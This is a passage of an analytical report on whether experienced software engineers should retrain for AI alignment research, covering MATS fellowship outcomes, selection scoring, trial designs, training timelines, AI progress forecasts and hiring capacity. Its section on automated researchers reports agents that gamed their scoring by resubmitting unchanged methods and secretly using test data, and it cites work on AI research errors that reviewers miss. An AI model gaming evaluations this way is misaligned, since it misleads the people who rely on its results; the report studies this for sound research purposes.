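The other 85 alumni did not reply. The true share was therefore between 36% (56 of 157), if none of them worked in alignment, and 90% (141 of 157), if all of them did. Neither extreme is likely. If non-respondents were half as likely as respondents to work in alignment, the share was about 57%. The table gives lower and upper bounds, calculated the same way, for a stricter definition and for a later group.

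| Group and outcome | Replies | Share of replies | Lowest possible | Highest possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First four programs, any alignment work | 72 of about 157 | 78% | 36% | 90% |
| First four programs, working or interning | 72 of about 157 | 49% | 22% | 76% |
| Spring 2024 extension, full-time safety work | 18 of 36 | 61% | 31% | 81% |

The second row matters because an independent researcher may have a good grant or may not have found a job. One alumnus in the 2024 survey called independent research "incredibly grueling and lonesome."

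The last row covers fellows who continued for four more months. MATS had admitted 36 of the 50 who applied to continue, so these were some of its stronger fellows. Five months after the extension ended, 3 of the 18 who replied had no work, 6 were independent researchers and 4 were pursuing a PhD. Most had wanted to join an existing safety organization, and MATS found no clear case of a fellow who had planned to join a leading AI company and did so.

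Fellows may have done better since then. The ninth-program announcement reports that more than 200 of the more than 450 people who had taken part in MATS were at organizations such as Anthropic, Google DeepMind and the UK AI Security Institute. That would be at least 44% of all participants, including those who had only just finished. If the count is right, the share working in safety is well above the lower bounds in the table, and the 80% figure for earlier graduates is believable.

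The employment results of a 2025 alumni survey are too inconsistent to use. MATS (2026) received 123 replies, mostly from recent fellows, and reports employment by program for 106 of the respondents. Across all programs, the table puts about 95% of them at AI safety organizations and 81% at leading AI companies, so at least three quarters would have to be at both. The accompanying text gives 50% to 80% or more at safety organizations. Someone probably miscoded the answers.

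Publications are a narrower outcome, but MATS tracks them for all alumni, including those who don't answer surveys. *Do application features predict post-program publications?* (MATS, 2026) covers 199 people from the fifth to seventh programs, 73% of whom had published at least one paper. The rate was 84% among those who went on to an extension and 62% among those who stopped after the main program. As at the NIH, selection may explain part of this gap, since MATS extends the fellows whose projects are going well.

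### How many would have entered anyway?

Alumni give MATS a lot of credit. In the 2024 survey, 78% of respondents said their publication "possibly" or "probably" would not have happened without it, though MATS combined the two answers, which makes the figure less informative. Only 8% of those who had passed a first round of job interviews said MATS had not helped them do so. One respondent wrote that Apollo Research, now a well-known organization that tests AI models for deception, would not exist without the program.

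A few were less sure. A former machine-learning engineer thought they would plausibly have improved more as an engineer by staying in their job, where the technical problems were harder. Another said the experience had been slightly negative and had slowed their involvement in the field. People are also poor judges of what would have happened without a program, particularly when they are grateful to it for paying for their housing.

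In the 2025 survey, 32 alumni named research or technical skills as something that had helped them, the most common single answer. But 30 named a stronger résumé, 24 professional connections and 21 a reference from their mentor. Answers about credentials and contacts outnumbered answers about skills by more than two to one. A reference can help an employer spot a good researcher it would have missed, but it can also just move one qualified applicant ahead of another without adding anyone to the field.

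Ryan Kidd, MATS's co-founder and chief executive, has argued that many rejected applicants are proficient researchers or engineers who can't find better options. He thinks the realistic alternative to MATS is for a junior researcher to apply for a grant, move to a city with a lot of safety research and hope to find a mentor. This may be true of many applicants, but if many of those rejected are already proficient, those admitted probably are too, and some of them would have found another way into the field.

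Rejected applicants often try again, and returning applicants do better than first-timers. According to MATS's *Do returning applicants do better than first-timers?* (2026), about 26% of applicants in summer 2026 had applied before. Of these, 15.2% made at least one mentor's list for an offer or the waitlist, compared with 6.2% of first-time applicants. The analysis attributes most of this gap to early screening, but its figures for empirical research don't support that. In that field, returning applicants were about 1.6 times as likely as first-timers to reach the final stage, and those who reached it were 1.8 times as likely to make a mentor's list. Returning applicants may have improved in the meantime, or weaker applicants may not have tried again.

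In the NIH program, the estimated effect on entry into research was about a quarter of the placement rate. If MATS placed 80% of its fellows and its effect was also a quarter of its placement rate, it would add about 20 researchers for every 100 people it admitted, or 25 from a program with 126 places. The real number could be much higher, because alignment has no equivalent of the medical residencies where the other NIH applicants could learn research. It could also be lower, since MATS admits a far smaller share of applicants than the NIH did.

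### Who gets chosen

In summer 2026, MATS used a language model to screen applications and give marks for several skills. For empirical research it combined the marks like this, according to MATS's *Did the 10.0 selection pipeline work?* (2026):

score = 0.50 × research skills + 0.35 × technical execution + 0.15 × soft skills

The technical execution mark is a weighted average of machine-learning engineering (50%), software engineering (30%) and mathematics (20%). If an applicant's research experience is far from the mentors' subjects, the research mark is multiplied by 0.60.

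This formula puts software engineers at a disadvantage. Suppose marks run from 0 to 10, and an engineer gets 10 for software engineering, 5 for machine learning, 5 for mathematics, 7 for soft skills and 3 for research in a distant field, for a total of 4.2. A PhD student with 5 for software engineering, 7 for machine learning, 7 for mathematics, 5 for soft skills and 8 for research on a closely related subject gets 7.0. The two candidates' marks for technical execution are almost the same. Software engineering makes up only 10.5% of the total, so even a perfect mark raises the engineer's total only a little.

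The score did predict whom mentors would choose. A common measure of this is the AUC, the chance that a randomly picked successful applicant had a higher score than a randomly picked unsuccessful one. A coin flip gives 0.5 and perfect prediction gives 1. The AUC was 0.82 among all applicants for empirical research, but this is partly circular, because most people with low scores never reached the mentors. Among the applicants who reached the mentors, it was 0.68.

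Mentors in interpretability favored mathematics and research skills. Mentors in control and oversight, which means limiting the harm an AI system could do even if it is misaligned, favored software engineering and soft skills. An experienced engineer probably has the best chance with mentors in control and oversight.

Applicants with contacts in the field also did better. Mentors chose 19.6% of applicants with a referee at an AI safety organization, compared with 7.2% of other applicants, according to MATS's *Do references (and their type) predict ranking?* (2026). They chose 4.4% of applicants with a referee in an industry other than AI. A referee in the field may be a sign of relevant work, so these differences don't show that the reference itself got people in. Still, someone who has spent fifteen years at a bank or a retailer will mostly have referees from outside AI, the type with the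 lowest selection rate.

Taking more safety courses is unlikely to make up for that. In MATS's *Do AI-safety engagement signals predict ranking?* (2026), the number of kinds of earlier safety involvement that applicants listed, such as courses and research programs, was barely more predictive than chance (AUC 0.53). The count gives equal weight to a weekend course and a year of research, so a good course could still help. Applicants' rankings of AI risks were more predictive. Mentors chose 15.1% of the fifth whose rankings best matched a reference ranking and 3.8% of the fifth whose rankings matched it least.

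### Can applications predict who will do well?

Being selected for a program does not guarantee good research. MATS asks mentors to rate their fellows on subject skill, research execution, knowledge of AI safety and commitment to its mission. The table compares these ratings with the information MATS had when fellows applied. The coding-test figures come from *Does the CodeSignal paradox replicate across cohorts?* (2026) and the last column from *What application features predict mentor-eval scores?* (2026), both by MATS.

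| Program | Coding test and admission (AUC) | Coding test and mentors' ratings (correlation) | Variation in ratings explained by the application |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seventh | 0.71 | −0.11 | 8% |
| Eighth | 0.70 | −0.18 | 34% |
| Ninth | 0.78 | +0.02 | 26% |

The coding test helped predict who got in but not whom mentors rated highly. These results don't justify the analysis's conclusion that MATS should drop the test or give it less weight, because only admitted applicants received ratings. Someone with a poor coding score usually gets in only if the rest of their application is impressive, and those other strengths may then earn them a good rating. A test can therefore be useful for screening thousands of applicants and still show no correlation with ratings among the few dozen admitted. The results do suggest that, among those admitted, a higher coding score is not a reason to expect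 better research.

In the last column, two of the three figures are above the 25% limit that the written summary gives for all three programs. But the table makes applications look more informative than they are. Each figure is based on only 55 to 67 fellows, and with so few people, a statistical model will seem to explain some of the variation even if its inputs are random. The analysis appears to use five inputs for the seventh program and nine for the others, so random inputs would explain about 9%, 14% and 17% of the variation. After the standard correction, applications explain roughly nothing, 23% and 12%.

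Reviewers' scores seem to predict mentors' ratings of fellows better than simple automated counts do. MATS's *Would 10.0 features have improved on 9.0's review approach?* (2026) compared the two for fellows in the eighth and ninth programs. Four reviewer scores, for things like research independence and publication record, explained 16% and 18% of the variation in mentors' ratings. Counts of the skills a language model found in the fellows' résumés explained 5% and 6%, hardly more than chance. MATS's newer scoring uses much more than these counts, and nobody has yet compared it with mentors' ratings.

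Mentors' ratings are an imperfect standard, too. The four ratings are so closely correlated that they mostly reflect one overall impression, according to MATS's overview (2026). They also hardly agree with reviewers' scores for fellows' research plans. *Is SRP/FRP a useful program-quality signal?* (MATS, 2026) reports that the correlation between the ratings and the plan scores fell from 0.23 in the seventh program to 0.06 in the ninth, and that the plan scores did not predict publications either. If two sets of experts disagree this much about people who have already done some research, we should not expect an application form to do much better.

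Mentors may judge people they have worked with quite differently from how a formula scores them. Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, runs a separate selection process, and 23 people who had trained with Nanda also went through MATS's regular one. Of these, 14 were rejected on their scores, but 8 of those were chosen anyway, mostly through Nanda's process, according to MATS's *Did the special-advance pathways add value?* (2026). It is too early to say whether Nanda or the formula was right.

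### Fellows with long experience in industry

The selection analyses don't report how applicants or fellows with five or more years of work experience fared. MATS's *How has the applicant pool changed across cohorts?* (2026) breaks applicants down by education, which is a poor guide to experience because someone with only a bachelor's degree may be 22 or 45. Its text also describes a growing share of applicants with only a bachelor's degree, while its table shows that share falling from 44% in the sixth program to 35% in the tenth.

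MATS's *Do referee types predict mentor evaluations?* (2026) offers the closest thing to a measure of performance. It compares mentors' ratings of 86 fellows in the ninth program by type of referee. The 21 fellows with a referee in the AI industry averaged 7.2 out of 10, compared with 7.5 for the rest. The 5 with a referee in another industry also averaged about 7.2. Differences this small could easily be chance, and fellows with a referee in academic machine learning, the most conventional background for this work, did no better. A referee's employer is also a poor guide to how long the fellow has worked. The ratings show no sign that people from industry do badly once admitted, but they could reveal only a very large difference.

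MATS's staff includes many people who arrived after long careers. Its research managers include a senior software developer of 18 years, a researcher who spent 12 years at Google and an actuary of ten years. Another worked for seven years as a data analyst for a baseball team, then took courses from BlueDot and AI Safety Camp and changed careers in 2025. Their work resembles that of the Amplifiers employers described to MATS, and it uses experience in running projects. But the staff page lists only people MATS hired, mostly to support research, so it can't show how many experienced people tried to become researchers and failed.

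In the 2024 extension survey, at least 60% of the 16 fellows who answered a question about their plans worried about being technically ready for jobs. One obstacle they named was that leading companies asked for three to five years of experience in software or machine-learning engineering. Mid-career engineers already have that experience, so they might find it easier than younger fellows to turn a fellowship into a job.

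### A lottery near the cut-off

MATS has more good applicants than places, so it could use a lottery to find out how much difference a place makes. In summer 2026, mentors chose 189 people, of whom 126 received offers and 63 went on the waitlist. MATS could have guaranteed places to the 63 strongest and filled the other 63 at random from the remaining 126 people, without requiring any mentor to take someone they had not chosen.

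Mentors look for particular skills, so a single lottery across all subjects would create poor matches. Instead, a mentor with one place left could name two people for it and choose between them by coin flip. Pursuit found it hard to combine random assignment with picking the most promising applicants, and this design would avoid much of that conflict. It would also lower the quality of the chosen applicants only slightly. Fine distinctions among the top fifth of applicants are "largely guesswork," according to the selection analysis, although mentors also have interviews and work tests to go on.

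The main outcome should be whether a person is doing paid, full-time technical alignment research two years after the lottery. By then, even fellows who took a long extension would have had time to look for work. Evaluators would need to follow the losers as carefully as the winners, using public profiles as well as surveys, and could pay people to reply. Mentors' ratings couldn't be used to compare the two groups because the losers wouldn't have any. Independent experts could instead assess research quality by grading each person's best piece of work without knowing who had won a place.

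To have an 80% chance of detecting an effect at the usual 5% significance level, each group needs about this many people:

*n* = 7.85 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] ÷ (*p*₂ − *p*₁)²

Here *p*₁ is the share of losers who end up in alignment research and *p*₂ the share of winners. The table assumes that half of the losers get there without the program.

| Share of winners in alignment research | Effect | People per group | Programs needed |
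|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 20 points | 91 | 2 |
| 65% | 15 points | 167 | 3 |
| 60% | 10 points | 385 | 7 |

MATS now plans to run three programs a year, so one year of lotteries could detect an effect of 15 percentage points. Reapplication would make this harder. If 10% of winners turned down their place and 20% of losers got into a later program, the two groups' participation rates would differ by only 70 points. A 15-point effect would then show up as about 10.5 points, and the trial would need roughly twice as many people to detect it. This problem was much worse in the WIA trial.

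A fellowship would need to estimate the effect on experienced engineers separately. If they made up a quarter of the people in the lottery, the winning and losing groups would each gain about 47 of them a year, and detecting a 15-point effect would take three and a half years even if nobody reapplied. Several fellowships could shorten the wait by running the same lottery and combining their data. Each would have to ask applicants how many years they have worked.

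MATS could start an easier comparison right away by tracing the people it waitlisted in past programs and comparing their later careers with those of the lowest-ranked people who received offers from the same mentors. The result would be less reliable than a lottery's because those who received offers would be slightly stronger on paper and some waitlisted people will have got in later. But MATS would only need to trace a few hundred people, many of whom have public profiles.

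## How long does an experienced engineer take to become productive, and is that soon enough?

An experienced software engineer probably needs five months to two years to become productive as a research engineer on someone else's agenda. Becoming an independent researcher takes roughly one to seven years. An engineer who already works at an AI company could help build safety measures into its products within a few months. These are rough estimates, because nobody appears to have followed a group of engineers from the start of retraining until their work was worth more than the supervision it required. Some forecasters now expect AI to outperform the best human researchers in 2027, before many people who start today would be ready.

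### What engineers already know

People learn to work in large codebases mostly by spending years in them. Employers told MATS Research that navigating production code, understanding existing infrastructure quickly and coordinating across teams were essential skills that many candidates for technical safety jobs lacked. MATS Research suggests giving fellows a shared codebase and computing cluster to practice on, but a program of a few months can't replace years of maintaining a large system. A mid-career engineer already has most of these skills.

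Debugging skills carry over less completely. In ordinary software, a bug often produces an error message or an obviously wrong result. A training run with a bug may finish normally and produce a model that is slightly worse than it should be, or one that looks better than it is because test questions leaked into its training data. Engineers already know how to narrow down a fault, but they have to learn to recognize faults like these.

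Infrastructure skills need little adaptation, because safety teams also run many experiments on shared machines and build sealed-off environments for testing models. Project judgment transfers only in part. Engineers are used to dividing a large task into pieces and noticing when one is going wrong. In *From Junior to Senior* (2026), an interview study, senior engineers said they make small changes because these cause fewer problems, while juniors try to ship too much at once. That habit is useful in experiments, because a result is easier to interpret when only one thing has changed. But a product team usually knows what it wants to build, whereas a researcher may have to drop a project because its question turned out to be a poor one.

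### What they have to learn

The best way to become a good machine-learning engineer is to get a job as one, according to 80,000 Hours. The usual substitutes are a bootcamp such as ARENA and reproducing published papers. Google DeepMind's test for applicants is whether they could reproduce a paper in a "few hundred hours". If that means 200 to 400 hours, one paper would take 5 to 10 weeks full-time, or 20 to 40 weeks at ten hours a week. That is the pace expected of an applicant, and most engineers would need some preparation to reach it.

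An Anthropic hiring manager described a different test to 80,000 Hours, which was whether someone could write a complex new feature for a major machine-learning library, or fix a very serious bug in one, with a few weeks' work. Strong software engineers may be closer to passing this test because it depends more on skills they already have. Both tests come from employers' own statements from around 2023. Coding agents can now do much of this work, so passing either test is weaker evidence of an applicant's ability than it used to be.

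The mathematics is a smaller obstacle. In *An Outsider's Roadmap into AI Safety Research (2025)*, a data scientist a month into the same move guesses that someone with a scientific or technical background can refresh the necessary mathematics in a couple of weeks, while a beginner would need at least six months.

Experimental design means arranging a test so that the result has as few explanations as possible. Suppose a new training method halves the number of harmful requests a model accepts. The model may have become better at recognizing harm, or it may now refuse many harmless requests too. A careful researcher would check for both, compare the model with one trained without the new method, and repeat the training with different random starting points. Engineers who have run A/B tests already know part of this. Most people learn the rest by reproducing papers and doing a supervised project,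 but there is no good evidence on how long that takes. In a ten-week fellowship, a newcomer may go through the whole process only once.

Learning the literature on a single topic is quicker. For people entering theoretical research, 80,000 Hours suggests 10 to 100 hours of reading, then another 10 to 100 hours of trying to come up with new ideas. Together, that is between half a week and five weeks of full-time work. The pivot penalty suggests that newcomers who skip a field's established knowledge produce weaker work.

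Research taste takes the longest to develop. People learn it by choosing questions, seeing which ones produce useful results and hearing what experienced researchers would have done instead. Much of this feedback arrives only when a project ends, so someone whose projects take four months sees the results of only six choices in two years. According to 80,000 Hours, the main benefit of a PhD is probably practice at setting and carrying out a research agenda. A PhD takes four to six years, but people can also become research leads by starting as contributors. MATS Research's interviewees said three-month fellowship projects are often too short to show whether someone can work independently or works well only under close supervision.

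### Estimates for three roles

80,000 Hours has seen exceptionally talented people move into AI safety from other quantitative fields in less than a year, and says others may need several years to build their skills. These are its own observations, and a career adviser is more likely to hear from people who succeed. The software engineer who became a MATS research manager started in 2024 and was still training in 2025.

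Failed moves are harder to find, because people rarely write about them and programs have little reason to publicize them. There appears to be no detailed published account of an experienced engineer who tried to enter alignment research and gave up. The closest evidence is the three MATS fellows who still had no work five months after their 2024 extension, though they may not have been experienced engineers. The data scientist had only just started when writing the guide, so it doesn't show whether that move succeeded.

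The table shows the estimated time to productivity in months, which is the sum of three stages. An independent researcher is productive once they can choose and carry out useful projects without close supervision.

| Role | Preparation | Finding a place | Supervised work | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research engineer on an existing agenda | 1–9 | 1–6 | 3–9 | 5–24 |
| Independent researcher | 1–9 | 1–6 | 8–72 | 10–87 |
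| Production safety engineer, already at the company | 0–2 | 1–3 | 1–4 | 2–9 |
| Production safety engineer, hired from outside | 1–6 | 1–6 | 3–9 | 5–21 |

Preparation for researchers ranges from a month-long bootcamp to 400 hours of evening study. Supervision for independent researchers ranges from a ten-week fellowship with a six-month extension to a six-year PhD. The other figures are assumptions, since neither employers nor programs have published measurements. For a research engineer, about a year seems a reasonable middle estimate: two months of full-time preparation, four months to find a job and six months of close supervision.

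The upper figure for independent researchers partly overstates the wait, because PhD students can do useful research before they finish. An engineer who starts as a contributor might become independent after two to three years, the same length of time the NIH trained young doctors. Injured Danish workers took much longer, about six years, to earn a degree and recover.

Production work differs because people can't study it outside the leading companies, according to MATS Research. An internal candidate mainly has to learn how to measure and change a model's behavior, while an equally good engineer from outside also has to learn the company's systems.

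### Do coding agents favor experienced engineers?

Employers told MATS Research that senior engineers were far more effective with AI coding tools than juniors. Most measurements appear to contradict this. *From Determinism to Delegation* (2026) summarizes three field experiments with 4,867 developers, in which access to an AI assistant raised completed tasks by 26% and less experienced developers gained the most. In a randomized trial, 16 experienced open-source developers working on their own projects took 19% longer with AI tools from early 2025, although they had expected to be 20% to 24% faster. *Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results* (2026), a systematic review, cites five studies in which juniors seem to benefit more. The results it reports for seniors range from losses to gains found only among experienced developers.

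These findings are consistent with what the employers said, because the studies measure how much people improve, while the employers were describing how well they perform. Suppose a junior engineer goes from 5 finished tasks a week to 7 with an AI tool, and a senior engineer goes from 10 to 11. The junior has gained 40% and the senior 10%, but the senior still gets more done. Counting tasks also misses badly designed code that somebody has to rewrite later.

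Much of the evidence is also out of date. *Agentic Delegation and the Language Frontier of Software Developers* (2026) notes that earlier experiments tested tools that complete code or answer questions, whereas an agent can carry out an entire task. Evidence on agents is limited. *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents* (2026) reports that during Microsoft's rollout of coding agents in early 2026, senior engineers were more likely than mid-level ones to try GitHub's Copilot agent, and juniors were less likely. One developer said the tools suited senior people, who can break work into small pieces and check the results. But trying a tool is weak evidence of using it well, and a senior engineer interviewed for *From Junior to Senior* said that some seniors direct AI less skillfully than juniors who began their careers with it.

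Evidence from code review is the best reason to think agents make experience more valuable. *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) studied 718 companies that adopted AI coding tools at different times. Agents made programmers more productive, but software output did not rise by as much. Reviews took longer and drew more comments, and a larger share of the code needed revision. If alignment research follows the same pattern, people who can tell good work from bad will become scarcer relative to the amount of work agents produce.

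An engineer entering the field is senior in software but junior in machine learning. Agents could help with the machine learning by writing standard training code and explaining papers, and the engineer's experience would help in checking the results. Faster experiments might also help people develop research taste sooner by letting them test more ideas in a year. No study has measured either effect. Agents also make skill at running routine experiments less valuable. MATS Research's interviewees expected demand for junior people doing that work to fall within two to five years, or between late 2027 and late 2030.

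### AI systems that do alignment research

That change has already begun in some kinds of research. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 look for training methods that reduce ten alignment failures, such as deception and sycophancy. Five agents worked on each failure in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read the literature, proposed a method, trained a small language model for about half an hour and sent it to a separate program for scoring. It then chose what to try next based on its own results and those of the other agents. The best methods reduced all ten failures, and the improvements carried over to a test the agents had never seen and to larger models.

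Twenty-eight safety researchers, who had worked in the field for an average of 2.5 years, were each asked to spend up to eight hours developing an idea. They submitted ideas for seven failures, after an average of 6.4 hours, and the best automated method beat the best human idea on all seven.

The contest was uneven, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge. The people could not test and revise their ideas, while the winning automated method was the best of about 150 attempts. The scoring made this worse. For each test, the score was the share of the possible improvement that a method achieved:

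(new score − old score) ÷ (perfect score − old score)

The researchers then took the geometric mean of these shares across several tests. A method that achieves 0.5 on each of three tests scores 0.5 overall, but one that achieves 0.8, 0.8 and 0 scores 0. One overlooked weakness could therefore reduce an otherwise good idea's score to zero, and the idea's author had no chance to fix the weakness. On three of the seven failures, no human idea both preserved the model's general abilities and scored above zero.

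Chen and colleagues also compared 30 new runs that started from the human ideas with 30 in which the agents chose their own direction, and the human ideas did not improve the results. This is more worrying for people considering retraining, because an engineer who retrained for two or three years would have about as much experience as the people who supplied the ideas. The automated work is also cheap. Five agents running for 48 hours at $4 an hour each cost about $960, plus computing time to train the models, while one person's eight hours at $150 an hour cost $1,200.

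The agents succeeded at a task with a clear score, and people had chosen the failures and the tests. *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) examines a less well-defined task, creating new benchmarks, and finds that people are still pivotal, especially in coming up with ideas. Together, the two studies suggest that agents are better at achieving a given goal than at deciding which goal to pursue. That may change, and neither study tested whether a newly retrained engineer would choose better goals than an agent.

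The automated researchers also cheated. Chen and colleagues excluded 2.4% of 1,601 runs, or about 38, for behavior such as resubmitting an unchanged method hoping for a luckier score, or secretly using data from the tests. The true rate could be higher, because they counted only the cheating they detected. But another copy of Claude read each method's code before it ran, so even checking research doesn't always require a person.

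### How soon AI could outperform human researchers

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) provides the most detailed evidence on how quickly AI research is speeding up. METR spent 11 weeks reviewing internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. It estimates that Anthropic is improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and tentatively attributes 80% of the current acceleration to help from AI.

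According to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), that estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace, depending on how one analyzes the benchmarks, and drops to 1.4 times when the analysis includes other companies' models. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check how well it supports the conclusion. Much of the evidence concerns tasks with clear answers. Automated alignment researchers also do best at those tasks, so the assessment is less informative about the judgment that experienced researchers provide.

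The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has since moved its forecasts much earlier. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) estimate that AI alone has sped up progress by a factor of 1.7, which is the result of attributing 80% of a doubling to AI on a logarithmic scale (2^0.8 ≈ 1.7). All of them now think that what they call a Superhuman AI Researcher will probably arrive in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slow development. Most of their simple extrapolations give dates between July 2027 and mid-2028. Their main model gives a median of February 2027 when they keep only the simulations that match their estimate of the current acceleration.

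In the typical simulation of that kind, AI had the research taste of a median human researcher by September 2026. If that is right, AI would be catching up in the skill that takes people longest to learn. But the forecasters inferred this from the overall pace of progress, not from testing AI and human researchers on choosing questions.

In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) calculates that superintelligence would arrive within a year if the acceleration kept compounding, but calls this a naive extrapolation. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment.

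The AI Futures Project's record is a reason to take its forecasts seriously but not to plan around a single date. In *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measurable progress in 2025 had run at only about 65% of the pace in their earlier scenario, a figure they later raised to about 75%. Daniel Kokotajlo then brought the median date for full automation of coding forward from late 2029 to mid-2028 in the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) changed little in their August *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, but less than three months later they concluded that progress had reached a speed that even their most aggressive model had given less than a 4% chance.

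### Is there still time to train people?

One argument is that newcomers will arrive too late. Someone who starts in January 2027 and needs a year to become a research engineer would be ready in January 2028, after the forecasters expect AI to do the job better. Someone who needs three years would be ready in 2030. Meanwhile, agents that cost a few dollars an hour would be taking over the routine experiments on which newcomers usually learn.

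Even if the forecast is right, people may still have something to contribute from 2027. Lifland and colleagues say a company has a Superhuman AI Researcher when it would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on a team of the world's best human researchers without any AI. AI could meet that definition while a team of people and AI still did better than AI alone. The definition also covers AI research in general, so a company might meet it through tasks with clear scores while its AI was still poor at judging whether a model is safe.

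*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), a paper by researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, makes the strongest case that this judgment will stay difficult. It points out that nobody can safely test a powerful model by giving it a chance to cause a catastrophe, so someone has to decide how much the model's behavior in milder tests reveals about what it would do when the stakes are high. No clear standard exists for that decision, and people may get it wrong in systematic ways.

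Bowkis and colleagues expect errors in AI-produced research to be harder to find than those in human research. Training rewards agents for work that people approve of, so the errors that remain tend to be the ones people are least likely to notice. Agents also make mistakes that reviewers don't expect. For example, an agent might name a file "scheming_test.py" and so reveal to the model that it is being tested.

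Copies of the same model may also make the same mistakes. Suppose three studies each have a 10% chance of missing a danger. The chance that all three miss it is 0.1% (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1) if their errors are independent, but 10% if they all share the same flaw. A reader who wrongly assumes the errors are independent will underestimate the risk by a factor of 100.

A larger volume of research could also increase the need for people. Suppose a team of 20 produces 100 results a year and spends a tenth of its time checking them, the equivalent of two full-time jobs. If agents raise the output to 1,000 results and people check each one as thoroughly as before, checking alone will take 20 people. Chen and Stratton found the same pattern on a smaller scale in code review.

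But more reviewers would help only if they could recognize the errors. Bowkis and colleagues base their argument partly on the limits of human judgment, and adding people with the same blind spots would not remove those limits. As remedies, they discuss training agents on easier tasks, in the hope that good judgment carries over to harder ones, and finding better ways to supervise AI. Both are unsolved research problems that need skilled researchers, whether people, agents or both.

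The case for more experienced people is sound, but it supports retraining engineers less than it first appears to. Newly retrained engineers could soon check whether code does what a paper describes, whether test data leaked into training and whether a result holds up when someone repeats it. AI is already taking over some of these checks. People will probably be needed for longer to decide whether a test measures the right thing, but that depends on research taste, which engineers take years to acquire. If the 2027 forecasts are right, it is better to recruit machine-learning researchers who already have that judgment, and engineers can help most by doing technical checks for them.

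### If the forecasts are wrong by five years

Forecasts of a technology that has never existed could easily be off by five years, although none of the AI Futures Project's revisions during 2026 was that large. A five-year error could only mean a later arrival, since 2022 has passed. The table shows how many productive months a person who starts in January 2027 would have before a Superhuman AI Researcher arrived at the end of 2027 or the end of 2032.

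| Role | Arrival at the end of 2027 | Arrival at the end of 2032 |
|---|---|---|
| Research engineer on an existing agenda | 0–7 | 48–67 |
| Independent researcher | 0–2 | 0–62 |
| Production safety engineer, already at the company | 3–10 | 63–70 |
| Production safety engineer, hired from outside | 0–7 | 51–67 |

With the later date, almost any engineer who could become a research engineer would have at least four productive years, so training people who are new to machine learning is worth considering. A research engineer would also have time to become an independent researcher and then supervise others. A PhD would still be risky, because someone who took the full 87 months would finish after 2032, although some of their research along the way could be useful. With the earlier date, starting a PhD makes sense only for someone who expects human researchers to stay valuable after AI has overtaken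 them.

Whether people study full-time or in the evenings matters much more if the forecasts are right. Spreading 400 hours over evenings instead of ten full-time weeks adds about seven months, which is more than half of 2027 but only a tenth of the time to the end of 2032. An engineer who expects the later date can therefore keep a salary while finding out whether the work suits them.

Two choices look good whether AI overtakes human researchers in one year or six. The first is for companies to move their own engineers into production safety work, where they provide useful help within months and could stay productive for years if AI advances more slowly. The second is to teach newcomers from the start to design tests and find flaws in AI-produced research. Agents can already run many of the routine experiments, and newcomers will need to question the results in either case.

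## How many newcomers can the field supervise and employ?

Alignment employers probably hire a few hundred technical newcomers a year, while fellowships expect to train at least 2,000 people in 2026. Employers mostly attribute this gap to a shortage of senior people who can supervise, although some organizations lack funded posts instead. Retraining experienced engineers eases the shortage of supervisors only if many of them later supervise others.

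### What employers report

The technical organizations that MATS Research interviewed in late 2025 had many talented junior applicants but too few senior researchers to supervise them. Even when money is available, a senior researcher can mentor only a few people well, and an organization that grows too fast can overwhelm its senior staff. Employers have therefore become extremely selective, and mostly look for experienced researchers who can set their own direction and contribute right away.

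The shortage also affects how employers judge applicants. They can't spare the time to correct a bad hire, so they rely most on having worked with the applicant or on a recommendation from a colleague they trust. They give less weight to credentials, interviews and even publications. Ordinary academic references are of little use because, as one person complained, "every professor says their students are brilliant."

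MATS Research picked from organizations it knew, choosing a mix of AI companies, nonprofits, for-profit safety firms, think tanks, government bodies and funders. One person conducted all 23 interviews, analyzed them and wrote the report. MATS Research also has an interest in one of the report's conclusions, that fellowships are an important source of new staff.

BlueDot, another training organization, heard much the same in *We asked 10+ AI safety orgs about their hiring needs*. Hiring managers wanted people who could lead work independently. They would accept a strong record from outside AI safety, which is encouraging for engineers.

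80,000 Hours got different results when it surveyed 38 leaders of organizations that work on making advanced AI go well. According to its *Survey results* (2025), the hardest people to find were chiefs of staff, people with policy experience, Mandarin speakers, and European citizens who know about AI. Neither researchers nor research supervisors made the list. The summary doesn't separate technical organizations from the rest, so research supervisors could still be the main shortage at the technical ones.

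### More trainees than openings

For summer 2026, about 2,200 people applied for roughly 120 MATS places with about 100 mentors. The mentors also spent some of their time choosing the fellows. According to MATS, 804 applicants went on to apply to particular mentors, and 519 of them were invited to a work test or an interview, about five for every mentor.

*Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (2026), a review of about three years of published material on hiring, forecasts that 2,000 to 2,500 people will finish research fellowships in 2026. Far fewer jobs seem to be available. By the narrow count, the technical workforce should reach almost 800 by the end of the year. That count was growing by 21% a year, and in *AI safety undervalues founders* (2025), Ryan Kidd of MATS puts the annual growth in working researchers at 25%. If growth continues at those rates, and 5% of staff leave and are replaced,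 employers will hire about 210 to 240 people in the following year. If the field employs 3,000 technical people, the same rates give 780 to 900 hires.

These figures estimate what employers have managed to absorb so far. Their capacity could be higher if better applicants came along.

Vacancy counts suggest a similar scale. In September 2025, the 80,000 Hours job board listed more than 300 AI safety roles. If each stayed open for four months, employers would fill about 900 a year, but the list includes non-technical jobs and some are never filled. AIS Hiring Snapshot's *The entry-level cliff in AI safety hiring* (2026) counted 69 open posts at eight safety organizations on June 17, 2026. Only about four (6%) were open to early-career applicants, while 46% had explicitly senior titles.

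This seems to favor experienced engineers, but the senior titles include chief of staff and director, which call for other kinds of experience. The snapshot also covers only organizations whose job listings a program can read, and employers fill many senior posts without advertising them.

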